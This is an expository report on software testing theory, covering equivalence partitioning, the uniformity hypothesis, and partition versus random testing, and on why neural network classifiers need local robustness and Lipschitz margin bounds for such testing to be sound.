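# Robustness as a precondition for specification-based testing of neural networks

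## What does specification-based testing assume about the system it tests?

Software testing means running a program on some inputs and checking the results. A program's input domain is the set of all inputs it could receive. Ammann and Offutt write in *Input Space Partition Testing* that this domain "might as well be infinite" even for small programs. Since nobody can test every input, a tester picks a few and uses the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

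Specification-based testing is a family of methods for choosing test inputs. The tester works from a specification, which is a statement of what the system must do, without reading the code. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, makes clear that the specification need not be formal. Testers usually group the inputs that the specification treats alike, try one or a few from each group, and take the results to hold for the rest. This method was developed for programs that people write line by line. Neural networks are instead trained on examples, and their output can change within very small regions of input. Whether the method still works for them depends on what it assumes, which testing theorists have been trying to state precisely since the 1970s.

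### A fare program

Suppose a program computes a bus fare from a passenger's age in whole years. Children under 5 travel free, passengers from 5 to 15 pay 2 euros, those from 16 to 64 pay 4 euros, and those from 65 to 120 pay 3 euros. For any other whole number, the program must report an error.

The aviation software standard DO-178C, as discussed in EUROCAE's *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), defines a test case as "a set of test inputs, execution conditions, and expected results" with a particular objective. One test case for the fare program is the input 40 with the expected result 4 euros. The oracle is whatever determines whether the output is correct. It is trivial here, since anyone can compare the output with the list of fares.

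A partition divides the input domain into non-overlapping subdomains that together cover it. The fare specification suggests six subdomains.

| Subdomain (age) | Required result | Chosen test | Boundary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | error | −3 | −1 |
| 0 to 4 | free | 2 | 0, 4 |
| 5 to 15 | 2 euros | 10 | 5, 15 |
| 16 to 64 | 4 euros | 40 | 16, 64 |
| 65 to 120 | 3 euros | 80 | 65, 120 |
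| above 120 | error | 130 | 121 |

Equivalence partitioning runs one test from each subdomain, which gives the six tests in the third column. Boundary-value analysis adds the inputs on either side of each border, ten here, because programmers make mistakes at borders. A programmer who types "older than 65" where the specification has "65 or older" produces a program that passes the first six tests but overcharges every passenger aged exactly 65. DO-178C calls for both techniques, according to *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a US Navy report on the meaning of the standard's terms.

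Most programs have several inputs, and some faults can appear only when certain values are combined. Suppose the fare also depends on the ticket (single or return) and on the time of travel (peak or off-peak). The four valid age bands then give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Combinatorial coverage is the general name for rules about how many of these to try. Four tests are enough to use every value once. Eight are enough for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different inputs occurs together in some test. In one such set, infants and adults each travel on a peak single and an off-peak return, while children and seniors each travel on an off-peak single and a peak return. Those eight tests would miss a fault that appears only for seniors on off-peak returns. The number of combinations grows quickly with more inputs. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating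 Functional Tests*, by Ostrand and Balcer, describes a method in which the tester writes constraints to limit that number and a tool generates the test descriptions.

### The premise behind one test per subdomain

ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, a study text for a testers' certificate, gives the standard reason for testing one passenger aged 40 to cover everyone from 16 to 64. If a test with one value from a subdomain (which the text calls a "partition") detects a defect, then a test with any other value from it should detect the defect too, so "one test for each partition is sufficient". Because this has to hold for every pair of values, it also implies the premise the technique needs, which is that if any one input from the subdomain passes, all the others pass.

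Equivalence partitioning assumes that a program treats values alike wherever its specification does. The glossary in imbus' *The software testing technical terms* describes a subdomain as a set of values that one expects the system to treat the same "based on the specification". Hierons likewise describes subdomains on which behaviour should be uniform according to the specification. A tester can confirm by reading the specification that it treats ages 16 to 64 alike, but this doesn't show that the program does, and the tester has deliberately not looked inside the program. In everyday use, nobody writes this assumption down.

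DO-178C builds the second claim into its definition of an equivalence class, which is "the partition of the input domain of a program" for which testing one representative value "is equivalent to a test of other values of the class". Cantone objects that the wording is inexact, because the partition is the whole division and an equivalence class is one member of it. The wording is easy to fix, but whether two tests are equivalent would still depend on the program, so nobody can identify an equivalence class in this sense from the specification alone.

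Cantone suggests counting two inputs as equivalent when they make the program follow the same path through its code. This yields a proper partition, but a program can be right on one input and wrong on another that follows the same path. For example, suppose children aged 5 to 15 should pay a fare of 2 euros, but the program charges them 20 cents per year of age. All these ages follow the same path, and a test at age 10 passes, but the fare is wrong at every other age in the range.

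In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that exercising every path is usually not enough. They also proved that a properly structured test can demonstrate the absence of errors, provided the rule for selecting test sets is reliable and valid. As Zhu and colleagues explain these terms, a rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the rule passes every such test set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set satisfying the rule exposes that error. To prove the theorem, suppose a program passes one such test set but has an error. By validity, another test set satisfying the rule exposes the error. By reliability, the program passes that test set too, which is a contradiction.

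The rule "one age from each subdomain" is always valid, because every age lies in some subdomain and the tester could have picked it. Only its reliability is in question. The theorem has little practical use, though. Zhu and colleagues report that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for programs in general. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, found that for any given program, a rule always has at least one of the two. If a rule is not valid for a program, the program has an error that every test set obeying the rule misses. All of those test sets pass, so the rule is trivially reliable.

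Weyuker and Ostrand moved the question from the rule to the individual subdomain and introduced the "revealing" subdomain. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990), who doubt on statistical grounds that partitioning adds much, use the plainer word "homogeneous" for this property, and this report adopts their term. A subdomain is homogeneous if the program either succeeds on every input in it or fails on every input in it. The property concerns correctness, so the outputs may differ from input to input. With the mistyped border at 65, the senior subdomain is not homogeneous because the program fails on one age and succeeds on the other 55.

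### Making the assumption part of the test

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, rebuilt the theory so that the assumption appears as a named component of every test. Their specifications consist of the names of the program's operations and a list of axioms, which are formulas that the operations must satisfy. One axiom for the fare program would be

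5 ≤ a ≤ 15 ⇒ fare(a) = 2 euros

To test an axiom, the tester substitutes a specific number for the variable *a*, runs the program to compute the fare, and checks whether the formula holds.

Specification-based testing starts from the exhaustive test set, which contains every axiom with every possible value in place of its variables. For most specifications this set is infinite. The fare program's set is infinite because there is no largest whole number to reject. The exhaustive set serves as a standard of correctness, but passing it amounts to correctness only under some minimal conditions, which *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* (Gaudel and Le Gall, 2007) states. The program must be deterministic, and its results must not depend on a hidden internal state. For example, a fare program that lets every thousandth customer ride free could pass once at every age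 and still be wrong. Every value the program computes must also be one that the specified operations can produce, and there must be a way to compare results.

Since nobody can run the exhaustive set, the tester selects from it. Bernot and colleagues insist that a selection of tests means nothing by itself, and they define a testing context as a triple (H, T, oracle). T is the set of tests, H is a set of hypotheses about the program, and the oracle decides for each test if it succeeded. For a program P and a specification SP, the tester's task is to choose H and T so that

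H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness(P, SP)

If a program satisfies the hypotheses H and passes every test in T, it is correct. A program that passes every test but is incorrect must violate H, and the test results do not reveal the violation.

They call a testing context practicable when T is finite, the oracle can decide every test in it, no correct program fails, and, given H, no incorrect program passes. The condition on the oracle is harder to meet than the fare program suggests. Bernot and colleagues give the example of an array used to implement a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Adding an item and removing it again should leave the stack as it was, but the array may still hold the removed item, so directly comparing the arrays from before and after wrongly reports a difference. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, mentions numerical analysis, where people may not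 know the expected results for parts of the input domain.

Most of the work in H falls to the uniformity hypothesis. In Gaudel's version, for a subdomain D and a requirement Φ, it reads:

for every t₀ in D: if P satisfies Φ(t₀), then P satisfies Φ(t) for every t in D.

A uniformity hypothesis on a subdomain D is the homogeneity assumption again, which means that either all inputs in D pass or none do. If the hypothesis holds for each subdomain, one test from each is enough. When those tests succeed, the hypothesis implies that every input in every subdomain passes. Because the subdomains cover the input domain, the program would then pass the exhaustive test set, which makes it correct under the minimal conditions.

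Bernot and colleagues warn against assuming uniformity over the whole range of a variable when the axiom has a condition. A tester who did that with the axiom for children might test it at age 40, where the condition is false and the axiom holds no matter what the program charges. The natural choice for D is the set of inputs that satisfy the condition. If that still seems too coarse, the tester can split it by "unfolding", which replaces an operation in the axiom with the separate cases of its definition. For an operation that checks whether a list of numbers is in order, unfolding gives three subdomains for lists of two numbers (the first is equal to, smaller than or larger than the second) and nine for lists of three.

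Lists can be of any length, so splitting alone never finishes. The theory therefore makes a second kind of assumption, called the regularity hypothesis, that a program which is correct on all inputs up to a certain size is correct on all inputs. Testing a fare program that sold group tickets would require a similar assumption, for example that if the program charges groups of up to three correctly, it also charges larger groups correctly.

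Bernot and colleagues admit that uniformity is a strong hypothesis and may look unreasonable. They defend it by saying that it "states explicitly what is often assumed when testing a program". This is a fair reason to write the hypothesis down, but it gives no reason to believe it. Their own tool chooses test values within a subdomain partly at random, because the first solution that a search finds is often a special starting case such as zero. If the hypothesis held, any value in the subdomain would do as well as any other, so the random choice looks like a precaution in case the hypothesis is false.

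### Stronger hypotheses, fewer tests

A test set only has to expose the faulty programs that satisfy the hypothesis H, because H rules out the others in advance. A stronger hypothesis rules out more faulty programs, so fewer tests can expose the rest. The two extremes are logically sound but useless. A tester who assumes only the minimal conditions must run the exhaustive test set, while one who assumes the program is correct needs no tests.

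For the fare program, restricted to the 121 valid ages from 0 to 120, the steps in between look like this.

| Hypothesis added to the minimal conditions | Tests needed | A faulty program that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| none | 121 | one with a hidden state, such as the free ride for every thousandth customer |
| uniform on the interior of each age band | 12 | one that is wrong at age 37 only |
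| uniform on each whole age band | 4 | one that is wrong at age 65 only |
| uniform over all valid ages | 1 | one that charges everybody 4 euros |
| the program is correct | 0 | any |

The second row is boundary-value analysis. The tester no longer assumes that the edges of a band behave like its middle, so they test the eight edge ages separately and add one test for each of the four interiors. In these terms, boundary-value analysis, which looks like a supplementary technique in the textbooks, uses a weaker uniformity hypothesis and requires eight more tests. The last column lists programs that violate the hypothesis in their row without failing any of its tests.

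The theory does not settle how far down the table a tester may go, which depends on the program. Gaudel and Le Gall report from case studies of conventional software that one or two rounds of unfolding were enough for good coverage in the professional judgement of test engineers. They also observe that every testing method makes assumptions, because a completely erratic or malicious system could pass any test set and fail afterwards.

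### Neural networks, distance and perturbation balls

To ask whether a neural network satisfies a uniformity hypothesis, one needs a few notions that the fare program could do without.

The neural networks discussed here are classifiers, which take a list of numbers, the input vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and return a category. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a vector of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this through several layers. The final layer produces one score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the label.

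A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's labels on a large set of examples mostly agree with the labels people gave. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, while the code that does the multiplying and adding can be short and stays the same whether the network recognises digits or traffic signs.

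Ages have an obvious order, so it is clear which ones are neighbours, but for vectors one has to choose a measure of distance. Two common measures are the largest single change, which is the maximum of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all positions i, and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the vectors (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the largest single change is 0.2 and the Euclidean distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), about 0.22.

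The longer the vector, the more the two measures can differ. If every pixel of the 784-pixel image changes by 0.1, the largest single change is 0.1, but the Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A statement that two images are "close" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a stated distance ε of x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

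Under the Euclidean distance this is a ball in the ordinary sense, in n dimensions. Under the largest single change it is a cube with sides of length 2ε, though the name stays the same. If the network gives the same label everywhere in the ball, it has local robustness at x. (DO-178C uses "robustness" for another matter, the behaviour of software on invalid inputs.)

Perturbation balls do not form a partition, and Cantone's example about plain numbers shows why. If two numbers are related when they differ by at most 2, then 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7, so closeness does not sort the numbers into separate groups. A uniformity hypothesis does not need separate groups, however, and Gaudel notes that the subdomains testers use sometimes overlap. For a single ball, the hypothesis is that if the network's label is correct at one input, it is correct at all of them. If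 the specification requires the same label throughout the ball, local robustness at its center x makes that hypothesis true.

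## Why could the assumption be made for ordinary programs?

Ordinary software is also discontinuous. Changing one digit of the input can send a program into a different branch and produce a different result. Testers still drew conclusions about whole subdomains from a few inputs, so sudden changes in a neural network's output do not obviously rule out doing the same. Whether they do depends on what supported the uniformity hypothesis for ordinary programs and how strong that support was.

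### Levers and programs

Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) argued in *Evaluation of safety-critical software* that an engineer who has tested a physical device under several loads can infer its behaviour under the loads in between, because physical quantities mostly change gradually. A programmer cannot do the same, they wrote, because the function that a program computes can change abruptly at any point. Musa and Ackerman (1989) had already warned in *Quantifying Software Validation* that changing a single bit of input may make a successful run fail.

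Hamlet, in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), asked what interpolation requires, with a lever as the example. An engineer applies various forces to the lever, measures the greatest stress inside it each time, and checks that the stress stays below the breaking limit. The results would mislead if the stress shot past the limit at one force that nobody tried. Continuity does not exclude this, because a continuous curve can have a tall, narrow spike between two measurements. Hamlet therefore adds a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so that for any two inputs

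|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

Suppose the stress changes by at most 3 units per newton and the engineer tests every 10 newtons. Every force in the tested range is then within 5 newtons of a tested one, so its stress is at most 15 units above a measured value. If all the measurements are more than 15 units below the limit, the lever is safe throughout the range. The engineer gets the figure of 3 units per newton from knowledge of the material, a source that isn't available for a program.

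In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, however, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman showed that many everyday programs are continuous or even Lipschitz, and gave a mostly automatic way to prove it. Sorting is one example. If the list (3.0, 3.1) becomes (3.2, 3.1), the relative order of the two numbers reverses, but the sorted list only changes from (3.0, 3.1) to (3.1, 3.2). The *Technical Perspective* on this work in Communications of the ACM attributes the practical success of testing to programmers, who "naturally strive toward continuity".

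That can only be part of the explanation. Hamlet points out that software is most useful where the specification is discontinuous, as it is for compilers and chess programs. The correct fare jumps from 2 to 4 euros at age 16, while the faulty program that charges children 20 cents per year of age produces fares that rise smoothly but are wrong at almost every age. A tester needs correctness, rather than output, to carry over from one input to its neighbours.

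Hamlet has a name for this, "failure continuity". A program P with specification S is failure continuous at an input x₀ if there is some distance b > 0 such that

P(x₀) = S(x₀) ⇒ P(t) = S(t) for every t with |t − x₀| < b

This is the uniformity hypothesis for a small ball around x₀. Hamlet's example is a program that should compute the sine of an angle to within 5% but always returns 1. It passes at every angle from about 72 to 108 degrees, so it is failure continuous at 90 degrees despite being useless. The definition also doesn't specify the size of b. If the inputs are whole numbers, every program satisfies it with b = 1, because the only whole number less than 1 away from x₀ is x₀ itself. A tester needs b to be about as large as the subdomain.

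### What the branches of a program guarantee

In an ordinary program, branches can make b large. Hamlet attributes discontinuity to conditional statements. A path is the sequence of statements a program executes on a given input. Along any one path, a numerical program computes a polynomial, so jumps can occur only at the borders between paths. A tester can look for a jump at a border without an oracle by comparing the outputs on its two sides.

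A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If it contains ten if-statements and no loops, it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so each path handles at least 1.8 × 10¹⁶ inputs on average. Those inputs all run the same lines of code, and anyone who reads the program can find the conditions that separate them from the rest.

Inputs on the same path can still differ in correctness, but only in limited ways. In the program that charges 20 cents per year, the fare plotted against age is a straight line, and so is the required fare of 2 euros. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so one test may miss this fault, but two tests at different ages will reveal it. More generally, two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most k, agree on at most k inputs. If both the program and the specification are such polynomials along a path, k + 1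 passing tests on different inputs show that they agree on the whole path. This replaces the uniformity hypothesis with a weaker one about the degree of a formula, which a colleague can check by reading the code. Real programs only approximate this, since loops can make the number of paths unlimited and rounding makes the polynomials inexact.

The same arithmetic suggests that a wrong formula gives a wrong result for almost every input on its path, so the failing inputs should form a connected range with few gaps.

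### Evidence that failures cluster

In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993), Bishop checked this on two Fortran programs with known faults. Both programs implemented the same nuclear reactor shutdown function, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority had specified. Starting from an input on which a program failed, Bishop plotted the failing inputs in 15 two-dimensional slices through that point, each varying two input variables and holding the others fixed. All 30 defects in the study occupied contiguous regions. Bishop calls these regions "blobs" but notes that many were angular and elongated.

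The structure of the programs explained much of the shape of the failure regions. One fault caused a failure on only about 1 in 10,000 uniformly random inputs, yet its failure region filled some slices completely because the fault depended on only one or two variables. Faults in or after the calculation of reactor power had failure regions with edges along lines of equal power. Later steps in a program could also hide an error, which removed parts of the failure region. For example, clipping a value to a permitted range may turn a wrong value into the right one.

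Bishop lists misplaced or missing boundaries, wrong table values, inadequate precision and approximate algorithms as typical causes of contiguous failure. The evidence is good for these two programs but harder to extend to others. Bishop concedes that the application was fairly simple and that many of the defects were large ones found during development, unlike those that remain in software already in use. The slices also all pass through a known failure, so they can't rule out another failure region elsewhere. Bishop's theory allows for such a region, since the steps before a faulty one may turn very different inputs into the same internal value.

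Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that one change to the program eliminates, regardless of the set's shape. They avoid the word "fault" because programmers can usually repair the same failure in many ways, and each repair would identify a different fault.

Contiguity helps a tester who spreads tests widely, because a wide failure region is hard to miss, but it can mislead a tester whose tests are all similar. In one of Bishop's simulations, a defect filled 10% of the input space and the input moved by at most 3% per cycle. If each input had been independent of the last, the program would have run for an average of 9 cycles between failures. With small steps, it ran for an average of more than 100 cycles after its first success. Once it had run for 100 cycles without failing, it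 was expected to run for more than 1,000 more. A long run of successes on similar inputs mostly showed that the current input was some distance from the defect.

### The Pentium division fault

Failures in conventional systems can also be rare and scattered. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The answer is 1.33382 to five decimal places, but the processor returned 1.33374. When the divisor was increased by one, the processor returned the correct answer. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would go wrong. The specification of division gives no reason to treat the two divisors differently, so a tester would have put them in the same subdomain and almost certainly seen every test pass.

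The processor computed each quotient one digit at a time, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up each digit in a table. Five entries that should have held the value 2 held 0. Bishop lists wrong table values among the causes of contiguous failure, and this fault was compact inside the table. But the remainder changes at every step of a division, so the pairs of numbers that eventually reach a bad entry are spread thinly over the input domain. Bishop's theory allows for cases like this, where a simple internal error produces many separate failure regions. Sampling inputs was a poor way to find the fault, but an engineer could check each table entry against the rule that defines it.

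### Perfect subdomains and proof

One might hope to avoid such surprises by using finer subdomains. Hamlet and Taylor examined the best possible partition. They grouped inputs by the output the program gives, with an extra group for inputs on which it gives none, and separately by the output the specification requires. They then intersected the two groupings, so each subdomain has one actual output and one required output.

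Every subdomain of this partition is homogeneous, because the program is right on all of its inputs if the two outputs agree and wrong on all of them if they differ. Hamlet and Taylor's theorem states that a test with one input from each non-empty subdomain succeeds if and only if the program is correct. If the test succeeds, every subdomain with differing outputs must be empty, since the test would otherwise have included an input from it and failed. The outputs therefore agree on every input, so the program is correct. Conversely, a correct program passes any test.

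They illustrate this with a program that reads three side lengths and prints the type of triangle. The program wrongly prints "equilateral" for some isosceles triangles and gives no result for some scalene ones, whose sides all differ. The table adds numbers to the example.

| Required output | Prints "equilateral" | Prints "isosceles" | Prints "scalene" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equilateral | (5, 5, 5) | empty | empty | empty |
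| isosceles | (5, 5, 8), wrong | (5, 8, 8) | empty | empty |
| scalene | empty | empty | (4, 5, 6) | (3000, 4000, 5000), wrong |

A tester who works from the specification knows the rows but not the columns. The tests (5, 5, 5), (5, 8, 8) and (4, 5, 6) cover every row, and all of them pass. To use the theorem, the tester would need to know whether the cells for wrong answers are empty, and repeatedly failing to hit them doesn't show that they are. Proving that they are empty would prove the program correct, making the tests unnecessary.

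Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partitions are flawed either way. If the subdomains are perfect, the work is a proof and involves no testing. If some large subdomain may mix successes with failures, the tester still has to decide which of its inputs to try, which was the original problem.

This is a strong argument against certainty, but imperfect partitions may still be useful. Hamlet and Taylor themselves call partition testing an essential part of software development, and consider specification-based subdomains particularly good at exposing logic that a programmer forgot to write. Measuring how much an imperfect partition helps requires statistics.

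### Partition testing against random testing

The natural comparison is with random testing, which draws the same number of inputs from the whole domain and ignores the partition. Let θ be the program's failure rate, the probability that it fails on a random input. Then n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If the tester instead runs n₁ tests in the first subdomain, where the failure rate is θ₁, and so on up to the K-th, the probability is

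1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − θ_K)^n_K

In Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model, a random input is equally likely to fall in any subdomain, and all the failures lie in one of them. With 50 subdomains and an overall failure rate θ of 0.01, the failure rate in the bad subdomain is 0.5. Running one test in each subdomain finds a failure with probability 0.5, compared with 0.39 for 50 random tests. At θ = 0.0001, a more plausible rate for released software, both methods find a failure with probability about 0.005. Even in the limit most favourable to partitioning, random testing is 63% as effective.

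Duran and Ntafos ran a less idealised simulation in 1984, which Hamlet and Taylor describe and extend. Each of 25 or 50 subdomains had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a rate below 4.9%. These subdomains are nearly homogeneous, which should favour partition testing, yet partition and random testing performed almost equally. In Duran and Ntafos's case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over 25 subdomains. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the numbers in this model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They also criticised the model because its average failure rate of about 4% is far too high for a released program.

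In another of Hamlet and Taylor's models, random inputs seldom hit the subdomains with many failures, and the gap between the methods widened to as much as a 0.71 probability of finding a failure for partition testing against 0.48 for random testing. In a third, random inputs hardly ever reached certain "hidden" subdomains. When a tenth of the inputs in those subdomains failed, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.88, far above the figure for random testing. Its lead shrank as failures there became rarer, and the two methods did equally well when about 1 in 100,000 of those inputs failed. Making the bad subdomains much less homogeneous reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by no more than 22%. They inferred that partitioning helps when it directs extra tests to places where failures are likely, and that homogeneity matters much less. They suggested "suspicion testing",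 which concentrates on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, or that someone changed late in the project.

Later work found a condition under which partition testing is never worse than random testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews results on allocating tests in proportion to the size of each subdomain. If tests are chosen uniformly at random within each subdomain, this allocation is always at least as effective as random testing, wherever the failures lie, and no other allocation guarantees this for every program. The guarantee holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. The probability that all n tests miss the failures is the n-th power of a weighted geometric mean of the subdomains' success rates. With proportional weights, the arithmetic mean is 1 − θ, so this probability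 is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is the probability for random testing.

The table gives the probability of finding a failure with ten tests in an example domain of 1,000 inputs. The domain is split into subdomains of 900 and 100 inputs, and 50 of the 1,000 inputs fail.

| Location of the failing inputs | Ten random tests | Proportional: 9 and 1 | Equal: 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in the large subdomain | 0.401 | 0.402 | 0.249 |
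| spread evenly | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| all in the small subdomain | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.969 |

The equal split does far better than random testing if the tester has guessed right about the small subdomain, and far worse if not. The proportional split avoids that risk but gives up most of the possible gain. Chen and colleagues report an experiment with deliberately inserted errors in which a version of the strategy with equal-sized subdomains improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. The improvement ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%.

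Ntafos objected in 1998 that exact proportions can require too many tests. Chen and colleagues reply that testers can approximate the proportions by giving each new test to the subdomain with the lowest sampling rate so far. They also say they never called the strategy optimal, and they recommend it for testers who have no idea where the failures are. In summing up the wider debate, Frankl and colleagues call random testing a surprisingly good competitor to partition testing, though seldom better, and note that partition testing can be much better in some constructed scenarios.

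One test per subdomain, the usual practice in equivalence partitioning, is generally not proportional, so it lacks even this modest guarantee. It can be justified only if the subdomains are nearly uniform or single out likely mistakes. For ordinary programs, the code and its history often provide evidence for either claim. Testers can read the conditions at each branch, see which formula covers which range of inputs, and find out which routines have had bugs before. The assumption can still be wrong, and testers who work only from the specification don't use this evidence, but it is available to anyone who examines the program.

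## Why does the inference fail without robustness, and what does that show?

Most of the evidence that supports the uniformity hypothesis for ordinary programs is unavailable for a trained neural network, because its weights come from training rather than from a programmer. To learn about a whole subdomain from one test, a tester therefore has to ask whether the network's label changes within that subdomain.

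### The argument

Suppose the network passes a test at one input t in a subdomain D. Three premises are enough to show that the result does not extend to all of D.

1. The specification requires the same label for every input in D.
2. The network passes on an input in D exactly when it outputs that label.
3. D contains a perturbation ball in which the network's label changes.

Given the first two premises, the specification allows only one label on D, so if the network's label changes inside the ball, the network fails on some input in D even though it passed at t. The ball can lie anywhere in D, so local robustness at t does not rule out this failure.

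The logic is simple, so any dispute is about the premises. Premise 1 is plausible for a small ball around a clear picture. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes work that approximates human judgement by treating two inputs a very small distance apart as the same. The premise is false if D includes inputs on both sides of the border between two required labels, because a correct network has to change its label there. Premise 3 is a factual claim that can be true of one network and false of another. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a change too small to see on a display can alter the output of many trained networks.

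The conclusion is only that some input in D fails, which could mean one input in a trillion or half of them. Ordinary systems can violate the uniformity hypothesis too, as the Pentium did.

### Counting correct functions

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, reached a similar conclusion starting from SQuARE, a standard that measures software quality with formulas built from counts. For example, functional correctness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. A function here is something the product should do, such as braking for pedestrians.

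The paper argues that a slight change in a machine learning model's input can drastically change the result, so engineers cannot count how many of its functions are correct. An engineer who counts a function as correct after a few tests assumes that it is also correct for all the other inputs it covers, which testing theory calls a uniformity assumption. The paper also finds the total number of functions uncertain, because pedestrians vary so much that detecting them could count as one function or as many.

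To see how widespread the problem is, they checked 366 of the standard's counts, called quality measure elements, against four traits of machine learning models. They judged 20 of the resulting 1,464 pairs to be affected.

| Trait of the model | Affected elements |
|---|---|
| lack of a requirements specification | 8 |
| lack of robustness | 7 |
| lack of transparency | 3 |
| lack of a design specification | 2 |

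Only three of the seven robustness entries concern sensitivity to small changes. The other four concern rare cases that a limited period of testing may miss, which Kuwajima and colleagues treat as another form of low robustness.

The paper presents an analysis and reports no tests on a network, so its 20 entries are judgements about which counts would stop making sense. The small total is also a poor measure of the damage, because one of the affected counts is the number of incorrect functions. However, "cannot count" seems too strong, because the paper also suggests repeating trials with small perturbations and including the variance in the quality measures, which would give engineers a count, though an uncertain one.

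### Tested inputs and all inputs

A claim that a network is robust may refer to the inputs that somebody tested or to every input in D. Robustness at every input means that, around each input in D, the label stays the same among all inputs of D within some distance ε. If D is also connected, meaning that any input in it can change gradually into any other without leaving D, then every input in D has the same label.

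To prove this, we can take any two inputs x and y in D and a path between them inside D, and divide the path into finitely many steps, each shorter than ε. The first step ends within ε of x, so the label there is the same as at x. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so y has the same label as x. The result also holds if ε differs from input to input and is sometimes tiny, because finitely many balls with these radii cover the path.

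If D consists of separate pieces, each piece needs its own test. Handwritten sevens with and without a crossbar might form two such pieces, and a network could be robust throughout both but classify every crossed seven as a two. On a connected subdomain, however, robustness at every input is equivalent to having a constant label, so a single passing test would cover the whole subdomain.

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that any classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one label fails local robustness somewhere. The label must change at some point on the line between two inputs with different labels, and every ball around that point contains inputs with different labels. In their example, a classifier trained on five numbers switches its label at about 0.6946. It is locally robust up to a distance of about 0.0054 at the training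 input 0.7, but it isn't robust at any distance at the switching point.

Their conclusion that attempts to certify robustness are futile follows only if robustness has to hold over the entire input space. A classifier must have borders between its labels, but the tester only needs those borders to lie outside D. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) accept the same mathematical fact but build networks that give no label in a strip between any two differently labelled regions.

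Robustness at the tested inputs alone guarantees much less. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the specification requires one label throughout. The network passes tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Even if it is locally robust up to a distance of 0.05 around each of these inputs, those ranges cover only half of the interval, and the network could be wrong everywhere from 0.16 to 0.24. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, note more generally that local robustness guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody considered, and that people usually choose the inputs ad hoc.

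Checking the ball around every input takes too much computation, even for networks small enough for local checks. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers therefore commonly "estimate" robustness over the whole input space from the balls around a set of inputs. This estimate can be useful, but it depends on which inputs are chosen.

In the example with five tests, if the network were robust up to a distance of 0.1, the balls would cover the whole interval and the five passes would extend to every input in it. A tester therefore needs to know how wide the balls are.

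### How far a single test reaches

One can calculate a safe radius from the network's scores. Let y be the label at an input x and let j be any other category. The difference between their scores is

gⱼ(x) = F_y(x) − Fⱼ(x)

The margin m is the smallest of these differences, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for all the score differences. Moving from x to another input x′ can then reduce each difference by at most K times the distance, so

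gⱼ(x′) ≥ m − K · d(x, x′)

The right-hand side is positive as long as d(x, x′) is less than m/K. Within that distance, category y still has the highest score, so the label cannot change. The reasoning is the same as in Hamlet's lever example, with the margin in place of the distance from the breaking limit.

Suppose m = 4, K = 40, and distance is the largest change in any single input. The safe radius is then 0.1, so if each input ranges from 0 to 1, all of them can change at once by up to a tenth of their range.

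Different ways of bounding the scores give different radii. Brau and colleagues start from a Lipschitz constant for the scores. When that constant bounds the largest change in any single score, their theorem divides the margin by twice the constant, because one score may fall while another rises. A network whose scores each change by at most 20 per unit of distance therefore gives K = 40. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives each score difference its own constant and takes the smallest resulting radius. If one rival category trails by 4 with a constant of 40 and another trails by 6 with a constant of 100, the radii are 0.1 and 0.06, so the second rival may be closer in input even though it is further behind in score.

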